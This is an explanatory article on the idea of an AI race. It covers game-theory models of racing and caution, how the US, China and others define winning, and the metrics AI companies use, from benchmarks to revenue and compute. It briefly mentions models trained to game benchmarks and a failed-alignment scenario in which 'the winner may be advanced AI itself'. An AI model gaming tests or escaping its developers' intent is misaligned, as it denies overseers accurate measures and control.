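# Racing in AI development: how governments, militaries and companies define competitive advantage

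## What is meant by a race in AI

An AI race is a competition whose participants believe that being first or ahead in artificial intelligence brings a large reward, and therefore value speed. The participants may be states (above all the United States and China), armed forces, or developers, meaning companies that train their own advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

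Much of the talk about racing concerns AI that does not exist yet or whose existence people dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most competent humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this as typical of the American debate. The slogan does not specify what there is to win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* contrasts a competition with "no clear prize or finish line" with the United States' goals of getting an atomic bomb before Germany during the Second World War and putting a man on the Moon in the 1960s.

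### The parts of a race

Anyone who says there is a race in AI should specify who is competing, what the winner gets, where the race ends, and what is lost by going faster. The usual answers differ for governments, militaries and companies.

| Runner | Prize | Finish line | What speed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Security, wealth and influence; at the extreme, dominance over every rival | AGI or superintelligence, for those who expect it soon; otherwise none | Regulation, public debate, time to negotiate with rivals |
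| Armed forces | Quicker and better decisions than the enemy's | None, since each gain invites a reply | Testing before a system enters service; human control |
| Developers | Customers, revenue, and early access to scarce chips, data and staff | Usually none | Safety testing, study of social effects, the option of delaying a release |

For states, the largest prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that "race" is the wrong word without such a prize. They point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because no level of output ends the contest and a country that falls behind can catch up later. Some officials nevertheless define victory in such open-ended terms. For David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, winning means that "the world runs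 on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That goal is about market share, which a country can lose from one year to the next.

Developers face the same uncertainty about where the race ends. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe a "perpetual" race in which firms try to stay ahead with no end point. The first firm to market can lock in customers who find it a nuisance to switch, and can hire scarce researchers before others do. But a later entrant learns from the pioneer's research and knows more about what buyers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantages of entering later may often be greater, in which case developers have much less reason to hurry.

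Haste in development can make a technology less safe. The V-22 Osprey is an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The defence analyst Paul Scharre cites the crash as a warning about AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is evidence about haste in general but only weak evidence about competition with foreign rivals. A race could also bring beneficial AI sooner, as Robert de Neufville notes in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising a paper he wrote with Seth Baum.

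### Arms races, patent races and ordinary competition

Scharre's main claim is that there is no AI arms race, based on a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. In an arms race, two or more roughly comparable states increase their military spending at abnormal rates because of each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year normal; in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated American military research and development on AI at $5 billion for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition". Military spending is an incomplete measure of military AI, though, because private companies pay for most AI development and an army can use a model that it did not pay to build.

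A patent race is closer to what AI developers do. Several firms work on the same invention, the first one gets an exclusive legal right, and the others may have spent their money for nothing. Such races speed up innovation but duplicate work. Askell and colleagues use economists' broader notion of a technological race, in which the first company gets the largest reward, and expect AI firms to behave similarly. In AI, however, no patent office decides who has won, and the winner cannot count on keeping rivals out.

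In ordinary market competition, firms try to be better or cheaper, and a firm that is a little late loses a little revenue. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, thinks this describes AI well enough. He sees dozens of private actors following market forces, and considers revenue and market share the most reliable measures of success.

Suppose two developers release similar chatbots in the same month. Whether this is an AI race or ordinary competition depends on what each firm would have done without the other. If both completed their planned tests and launched when the product was ready, they are competing as carmakers do. A racing incentive is a reason to go faster, or to accept more risk, that exists only because a rival might get ahead. One firm's managers acted on such an incentive if they cut a month of safety testing because they had heard the rival's launch date and feared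 that users would settle on the first chatbot they tried. One firm can be racing while the other is not. An outsider cannot tell from the release dates alone whether a firm was racing, but a test plan that shrank after news of the rival's launch would be much better evidence. Even if both firms were racing, this would not be an arms race, since no military budget is growing in response to another, and it would be a patent race only if the earlier release date secured an exclusive right.

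Even then, the managers may have misjudged their own interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, imagines chess champions playing fiercely in a place where all the prizes are for checkers. Someone watching them would be wrong to infer that chess is how to win. Likewise, the fact that many people are building AI fast does not show that doing so is good for them.

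### Speed and safety as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, offers a way to state the disagreement exactly. Two players, A and B, each choose to be cautious or to race, and numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give these numbers for the view that states should race to AGI:

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
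| **A is cautious** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from caution and 2 from racing. Racing gives A more in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which caution is never the best reply. The exact figures matter little, because the result depends on their order.

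Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the table. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophes that would also harm the winner. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may not gain a decisive advantage when rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They raise the value of mutual caution from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers further and might ease military tension.

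| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 3 |
| **A races** | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Now caution is the best reply to caution (5 against 3), while racing is still the best reply to racing (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone. The outcome the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A believes that B will be cautious with probability *p*, caution is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so caution is better whenever *p* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, caution is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so racing is better however much A trusts B.

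The argument depends mostly on raising the value of mutual caution from 3 to 5. After the first two revisions, racing alone and mutual caution are both worth 3, so racing still never does worse than caution. The game becomes a stag hunt only if mutual caution is worth more than a solo lead, and someone who thinks the leader will dominate the world can reject that assumption. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also describes a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), either game can arise. Two states must race when each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe, which is most likely when they are level. If they consider the catastrophe bad enough, they face a trust dilemma.

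Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at the stag hunt, but through a different argument. They observe that one country's use of a model does not prevent another from using it, and that anyone can run the models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes. This argument works well for the benefits of AI but is weaker for supremacy, which two rivals cannot both have.

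### Where the pressure comes from

Among companies, the prisoner's dilemma tends to take the form of a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others do or might. Each is trying to reduce its safety cost, which is the time, money or performance an actor gives up to make its AI safer. In Askell and colleagues' account, one firm moves resources from safety to development, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others do the same to recover their places, and the order ends up much as before while all the products are riskier. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually lower safety in this way, most plausibly because regulation, lawsuits and wary buyers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. Askell and colleagues thought these restraints were weaker in AI, where buyers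 can hardly judge a system's safety and much of the harm may fall on third parties.

States have no regulator above them, and they face a version of the problem called the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another sees them as a threat and responds in kind. Scharre cites the First World War, when Germany worked on chemical weapons partly because it feared French research on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. AI may worsen the dilemma because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it like planes or missiles. Each government has to guess how much progress the other has made, and may overestimate it.

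The pace of development also affects alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of speed reply that alignment research needs advanced models, both as objects of study and as research assistants, so slowing AI down would slow this research as well. If both are right, the net effect depends on how much researchers learn from a stronger model compared with what they lose by having less time. Failed alignment would also change who wins. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that "the winner may be advanced AI itself", whereas in a classic arms race one of the parties could at least come out ahead.

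A small lead could be important because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, a developer a few months ahead could pull away from its rivals, and the race would have something like a finish line. Rendall and colleagues consider the use of AI agents to write code for AI engineering arguably an early stage of this process. How far it will go is uncertain. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and new designs must still be manufactured and procured before they change an economy or an army.

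### From academic papers to government policy

In 2015 prominent AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that developing autonomous weapons could start a global arms race, and in 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of competing AI projects that skimp on safety. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles and technology companies took up the theme of a race, as Transformer recounts. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that the spreading talk of a race carried risks of its own. In a Democratic presidential debate in 2019, Andrew Yang said that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", a framing that an article in Foreign Policy (2019) called wrong and counterproductive. In 2021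 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter export controls, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). The White House published the plan in July as America's AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" in its title.

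## How governments define winning

### The United States

Since January 2025, the declared aim of American AI policy has been dominance. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump presented global AI dominance as a means of promoting human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order defines only "artificial intelligence", and an official could not tell from the text whether the country had become more dominant over the previous year. Trump also told his advisers to review agencies' actions under Biden's revoked order and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new goal.

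The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) comes closer to a measure of winning. According to the plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem consists of chips, data centres, models and applications, together with the companies and programmers who build on them. A large ecosystem could bring control over standards because changing supplier is expensive. A Brazilian hospital-software firm that has written its product for American models and chips would have to rewrite and retest much of it to switch. As more firms come to depend on American suppliers in this way, others have more reason to make their products compatible with American ones, whatever a standards committee decides.

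By this definition, exports count as progress. On 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning all the layers from chips to applications, and another to speed up permits for data centres. The government's *AI Action Plan* website lists both orders. The White House also compares the contest to the space race, although no size of ecosystem would end it the way the Moon landing ended the space race.

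Trump's statements in the second half of 2026 were about the US lead over China. In August he said the United States was "way ahead" and wanted only regulation that would let American companies "continue to lead", according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). In early September he said the country was leading "very substantially", and IANS's *US 'very substantially' leading China in AI* (2026) reports that he thought staying ahead required faster construction of AI infrastructure, more energy and investment in advanced manufacturing. On 13 September, in Ireland, he said of the lead, "I want to keep it that way", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help to address the technology's risks. By 20 November,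 according to the newspaper El Watan (2026), the winner of the race would win everything.

These remarks describe winning both as a lead the country already has and as a final victory still to come. Trump has not said what would count as that victory.

### China

China's government has published numerical goals for AI, mostly for how widely it is used. The State Council, the government's executive branch, set them in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus in English. The policy calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation, including applications such as crop breeding, elder care and disaster warning. The targets are imprecise because they combine devices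 such as phones and cars with software agents. If nearly everyone bought a phone with a built-in assistant, officials could report success even if factories and hospitals had changed very little.

China's legislature approved the current five-year plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). None of the 20 headline indicators in the People's Republic of China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* concerns the quality of AI models. The closest are targets for research spending to grow by more than 7% a year and for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. The plan also commits the government to an "independent, controllable" set of hardware and software, lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms, and support for open-source development, in which developers publish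 their models for anyone to download and adapt.

Self-reliance is partly a response to American restrictions on chip sales. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains how the plan would get more out of the chips China already has. The state would pool computing power in a national network and send work to data centres with spare capacity. It would also stop local officials from building unneeded data centres and move companies from their own scattered machines to large cloud providers.

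China's foreign policy on AI uses the language of cooperation. Three days after the American plan came out, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It describes AI as an "international public good", names the United Nations as the main channel for governing it, and promises developing countries help with infrastructure and training. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that a further plan, from July 2026, encourages countries to build open-source communities together and calls for better access to computing power. Such cooperation also helps China compete, because countries that train their engineers on Chinese models are likely to buy Chinese cloud services later and may support Chinese positions in standards bodies.

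Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concludes in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. To save computing power, they build models that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text, and they store the numbers inside a model with less precision. To spread their models, they give them away and charge for help using them. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In physical products, Chinese companies benefit from existing supply chains for cars, phones and batteries. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of Congress that one of these companies, Unitree, had announced that it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

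Some of the efficiency may come from distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported that others distilled their models, and Anthropic attributed large campaigns to several Chinese developers. Chan considers distillation only part of the explanation, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese developers have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

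Whether China is also racing to AGI is more contested. Chan told Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". But Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) identifies the plan as the first major national policy document to mention AGI. The mention is a short clause about exploring paths towards "general AI", in a list that also covers agents and robots. The plan also provides for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters, which would be useful for building frontier models.

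Published plans are weak evidence of private intentions, and China's emphasis may partly reflect necessity. Chan lists shortages of chips and capital among its causes. If China could buy as many chips as it liked, it might care more about frontier AI. But Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful American AI chip, to protect Chinese chipmakers, even after Washington had agreed to allow its sale. A government whose overriding aim was to reach AGI within a few years would probably have bought the better chip.

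The two governments also resemble each other more than their slogans suggest. In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, against six in the previous one. He finds that both countries treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite their risks. He considers the role of the state the largest difference, since Washington wants to remove barriers and Beijing wants to organise supply. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* traces the idea of an AI race to "Western notions of winner-takes-all capitalism". That is hard to reconcile with a Chinese plan whose drafters hope for the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition", although they were writing about the whole economy.

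### Europe, Britain and smaller powers

Few other governments expect to have the best model or the most chips. They usually aim for sovereignty, which here means being able to use and govern AI without needing permission from a foreign company or state. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The AI Act also gives the EU influence, because foreign developers must follow it to sell in Europe and may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere.

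Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aimed for the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and recommended increasing public computing capacity for research twentyfold by 2030. Britain's market is too small for it to impose AI rules, but it also seeks to influence them through its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and more recently through a proposed international compact.

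Smaller and poorer countries put access to AI first. India subsidises computing power for its researchers and start-ups, while the United Arab Emirates has offered land, energy and money for large data centres with American chips. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects such middle powers to build systems outside the great powers' rivalry, at the risk of getting caught in it. Free Chinese models make this easier, since a government can run a downloaded model on its own machines even if relations with the supplier worsen. It would still need chips, and later versions might not be free. Unlike dominance, sovereignty and access are goals that many countries can achieve at the same time.

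### Who is ahead on each measure

Colin Kahl, a political scientist at Stanford and a former senior Pentagon official, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that Washington is wrong to imagine a single finish line and a single victor. Kahl sees separate contests over the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that the world uses, and the integration of AI into robots, factories and weapons. An advantage in one does not automatically become an advantage in another. Earlier, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, had counted at least five races, including those to integrate AI into the economy and into national security organisations. (Armed forces have their own measures of advantage, which the Pentagon's AI strategy mostly puts in terms of speed.)

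The figures below are from the first four months of 2026, unless the table gives another date.

| Measure | United States | China | Who is ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | The most capable models overall | 7 of the top 28 models; several months or more behind | United States | Caixin; Chan |
| Computing power | About 70% of the world's AI computing power | About 10% | United States | Foreign Affairs |
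| Adoption: driverless taxis | Commercial service in 6 cities | More than 20 cities | China | DigiChina |
| Adoption: cloud computing | Utilisation rate of about 60% | About 28% | United States | DigiChina |
| Spread: downloads from Hugging Face | Fewer in total | More in total | China | Brookings |
| Spread: direct revenue from models | More | Less | United States | Chan |
| Energy | A growing shortage for data centres | More than 540 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025 | China | Chan |
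| Self-reliance in AI chips | Designs the most advanced chips | Domestic chips had nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025 | United States, with China gaining | Chan |
| Standards | Relies on the size of its ecosystem | Relies on open models, the UN and international standards bodies | No agreed measure | White House; China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

The United States leads clearly on the measures that matter most for building a frontier model. Spending also favours the United States. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, planned about $53 billion over three years. Which country leads on adoption depends on the indicator. China leads on driverless taxis, and the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang credits its regulators with opening test zones and writing rules for insurance and liability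 early. The United States leads on cloud use because many Chinese state companies and agencies still run their own computers. The leader in exports also depends on the measure, since free downloads extend the reach of Chinese models without earning money, while American models earn money from subscriptions.

American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, so model quality does not rise in proportion to computing power. The Chinese energy figure covers the whole economy, and about 80% of the new capacity is solar and wind, which do not produce all the time. Chinese developers' main difficulty is getting enough chips, which limits how much electricity they can use. American developers have the chips but are now short of energy. Chan cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres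 will consume 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly 9% of the country's electricity demand and more than double their 2024 consumption.

How a government measures winning affects its policy, and one government can hold two measures that conflict. In December 2025 Trump permitted sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Those who define winning as market share could welcome the decision, since it brings revenue and keeps Chinese programmers working with American hardware. Measured by computing power, it was a concession because it gave China more of the computing power it lacked. Kahl thinks such sales make "asymmetric" bipolarity more likely, meaning a world with two AI powers that have different strengths. American firms would lead in advanced AI services, while Chinese firms would spread cheaper technology and put AI into machines.

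Kahl's argument depends on the contests staying fairly separate. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement would answer that the best models will soon help design better chips, robots and factories, so a lead in models would spread to every other contest. The evidence from early 2026 favours Kahl, since the United States clearly led in models while China had an advantage in making robots and building power plants. That could change, and people also disagree about how much a lead in models is worth.

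### National AI rankings

Several organisations try to reduce a country's standing in AI to one number. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses measures such as research papers, patents, notable models, private investment and AI jobs. The Global AI Index by the British news company Tortoise Media combines indicators of investment, innovation and implementation. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, assesses how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Because the three indexes measure different things, their rankings can differ without any of them being wrong. In the 2024 editions, Stanford ranked Britain third and Tortoise ranked Singapore third, both behind the United States and China, while Oxford Insights ranked China outside the top ten.

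The compilers generally convert each indicator to a common scale, give it a weight and add up the results. The choice of weights can change the ranking. Suppose an index used only two rows of the table above, computing power and cities with driverless taxis, and gave the leader in each 100 points and the other country a proportional score. The United States would get 100 for computing power and 30 for taxis, and China would get about 14 and 100. With equal weights, the United States wins by 65 to 57. If computing power counts for less than about 45% of the total, China wins. The data can't show which weight is right. The compiler has to decide what AI is for, and readers who see only the final list will not notice that decision.

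Critics also distrust the indicators used in the rankings. Patents and papers are easy to count, but a thousand minor patents may matter less than one good idea, and researchers who are rewarded for volume will produce more of both. Figures for private investment miss much of what states spend. Totals favour large countries, while figures per head favour small, rich ones, which is one reason Singapore does so well in some rankings. Military and secret work hardly appears. Ministers usually quote a country's overall position, which is the least informative part of a ranking. The rankings are still useful for looking up individual indicators, and Stanford lets users change the weights themselves.

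### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a more basic objection to most talk of who is ahead. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries have risen more by using new technologies widely than by inventing them first or dominating the industry that makes them.

Ding's argument is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which improve over time and are used in nearly every industry. Most of their economic benefit comes from those uses, and it arrives slowly, often over decades, because firms have to reorganise their work and train people. Ding therefore argues that the advantage goes to the country with the best "skill infrastructure", which a few brilliant laboratories cannot replace. The term covers the schools, universities and professional bodies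 that train ordinary engineers in large numbers.

Ding supports this with history. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. The United States was weaker in science but spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by colleges that trained many mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to American firms adopting computers across a wider range of industries.

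By Ding's theory, the share of ordinary firms that use AI well would be a better measure of advantage than how early a country builds the best model. AI Plus seems to fit that theory. But Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that rankings which reward invention exaggerate its strength. The low rate of cloud use fits that view. So does the gap between research and business that Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents, describes in the DigiChina forum. Much Chinese research takes place in state universities and institutes, far from the companies that could apply it, and the new five-year plan repeats and strengthens the previous plan's call to put companies at the centre of innovation. If Ding is right, the 70% and 90% targets measure what matters, but China would still have to train the engineers needed to meet them.

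There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern will hold. In Ding's cases, the supply of people who knew how to use new technology, such as electric motors and computers, determined how quickly it spread. An AI system that can write software, redesign a workflow and teach its users would do part of those people's work, so a country with the best models might also spread them fastest. Access could also differ, because a factory kept the machine tools it bought, whereas the owner of a closed model can cut off a foreign customer overnight or keep its best system for itself. Ding's three cases also span two centuries and concern long-run economic growth, so they are little help to a government worried about what a rival could do with a superior model in the next two or three years.

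The writer Dan Wang takes a position between these views. Wang doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", which requires both good models and their spread through society. The Lowy Institute quotes Wang's advice that the United States build more power generation, revive manufacturing and work out how companies can use AI, because China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

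How far Ding's history applies to AI depends largely on how much of the work of adoption AI can do itself. In offices and software companies, AI may do much of it, and a better model can reach customers within days. Power lines, hospitals and assembly plants change more slowly because someone has to build equipment, obtain permits and take responsibility for accidents. A government has reason to concentrate on the best model if it expects most of the gains to come from offices and software, and on engineers and electricity if it expects them to come from infrastructure, health care and manufacturing.

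## How AI companies define being ahead

AI companies measure their position more often than governments do and use a wider range of metrics. Each metric encourages a different kind of effort and can be misleading.

| Yardstick | What it rewards | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Skill at tasks that are easy to grade | Developers can train models for the test |
| Release date | Being first with a new capability | A rival may match it within days |
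| Users | Reach and habit | Companies count users differently, and free users cost money |
| Revenue | Work that customers will pay for | Losses can grow at the same time |
| Price per task | Efficiency | A developer can sell below cost |
| Computing power secured | The ability to train and run larger models | A contract is not a working data centre |
| AI's share of research | Faster progress later | Developers choose the definition and do the counting |

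### Benchmarks and combined indices

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of grading the answers. Most benchmarks cover one skill, so independent organisations combine them. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale of general capability. In its original form, the index assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and predicts that the model's score on the benchmark will be

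1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on that test. Epoch looks for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, which lets it compare two models that were given different tests.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on this index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch originally set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. At that pace, five points represent three or four months of progress. Small gaps are also uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, at only 72%. Such estimates partly address a 2025 complaint by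 Axios that nobody could say with confidence which of two models was smarter, but only for the skills that benchmarks cover.

The choice of tests affects the size of a lead. The Intelligence Index, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, widened from 3 points to 12. The change of tests probably explains much of the increase.

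Organizations that compile AI indexes have to keep changing the tests because models become too good for them and developers have a reason to game them. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped from its index a well-known set of science questions on which the best models could hardly improve. It also gave more weight to tests that developers cannot see, which now make up 60% of the index.

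A model's rank is also a poor guide to how much real work it can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded their work as a colleague's would be graded. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

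### Ahead on one measure, behind on another

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model, while OpenAI offered the best value at most levels of performance. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It also compared cost per task. OpenAI had most of the models on the "Pareto frontier" for cost, meaning models that no cheaper model matches or beats, and Anthropic and Meta had the rest.

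List prices alone don't show which model costs less to use, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the same prices for Fable 5.2. If a model charges $40 per million output tokens and writes 10,000, the output costs 40 cents. If another charges $10 per million but needs 60,000, the output costs 60 cents.

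A laboratory with a very hard research problem could reasonably conclude from these results that Anthropic was ahead, while a firm that processes a million invoices a month could conclude that OpenAI was. OpenAI's smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, the company's best model until that month, at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* accordingly advertises professional results using fewer tokens and at lower cost.

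Even the order of the top models depends on who ranks them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Lee found a similar split in the previous generation in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

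Being first to release a model can be a very short-lived advantage. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that the replacement scored one point below GPT-6 Astra and cost $0.72 per task instead of $3.26. (How quickly rivals catch up also affects what a lead is worth.)

### Users, revenue, computing power and research

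Companies count users over different periods, which makes their totals hard to compare. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Google announced 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Monthly totals include people who use an app too rarely to appear in every weekly total. Many users also pay nothing. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic in "pole position", largely because it had focused on business customers early.

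Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to figures from its share prospectus reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it had bought expensive computing power on short contracts. The quarter would look excellent by sales but like a setback by operating profit.

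Computing power measures what a developer will be able to do later. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Developers buy so far ahead partly because everyone else does. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. If a company kept buying at a constant rate, its share of new capacity would halve in that time.

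The share of research done by AI is the newest of these measures and the least settled. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an AI system working as a research intern by September 2026 and as a full researcher by March 2028. Developers care about this share because AI that does research could lead to recursive self-improvement. A high figure may attract investors and worry safety researchers for the same reason. But the figure depends on what developers count. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code while people choose the experiments and interpret the results, the company could report a share close to 100% by counting lines of code, or a small one by counting decisions. Outsiders can instead look for an effect on the pace of progress. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single data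 point.

### How a lead becomes something a company cannot afford to lose

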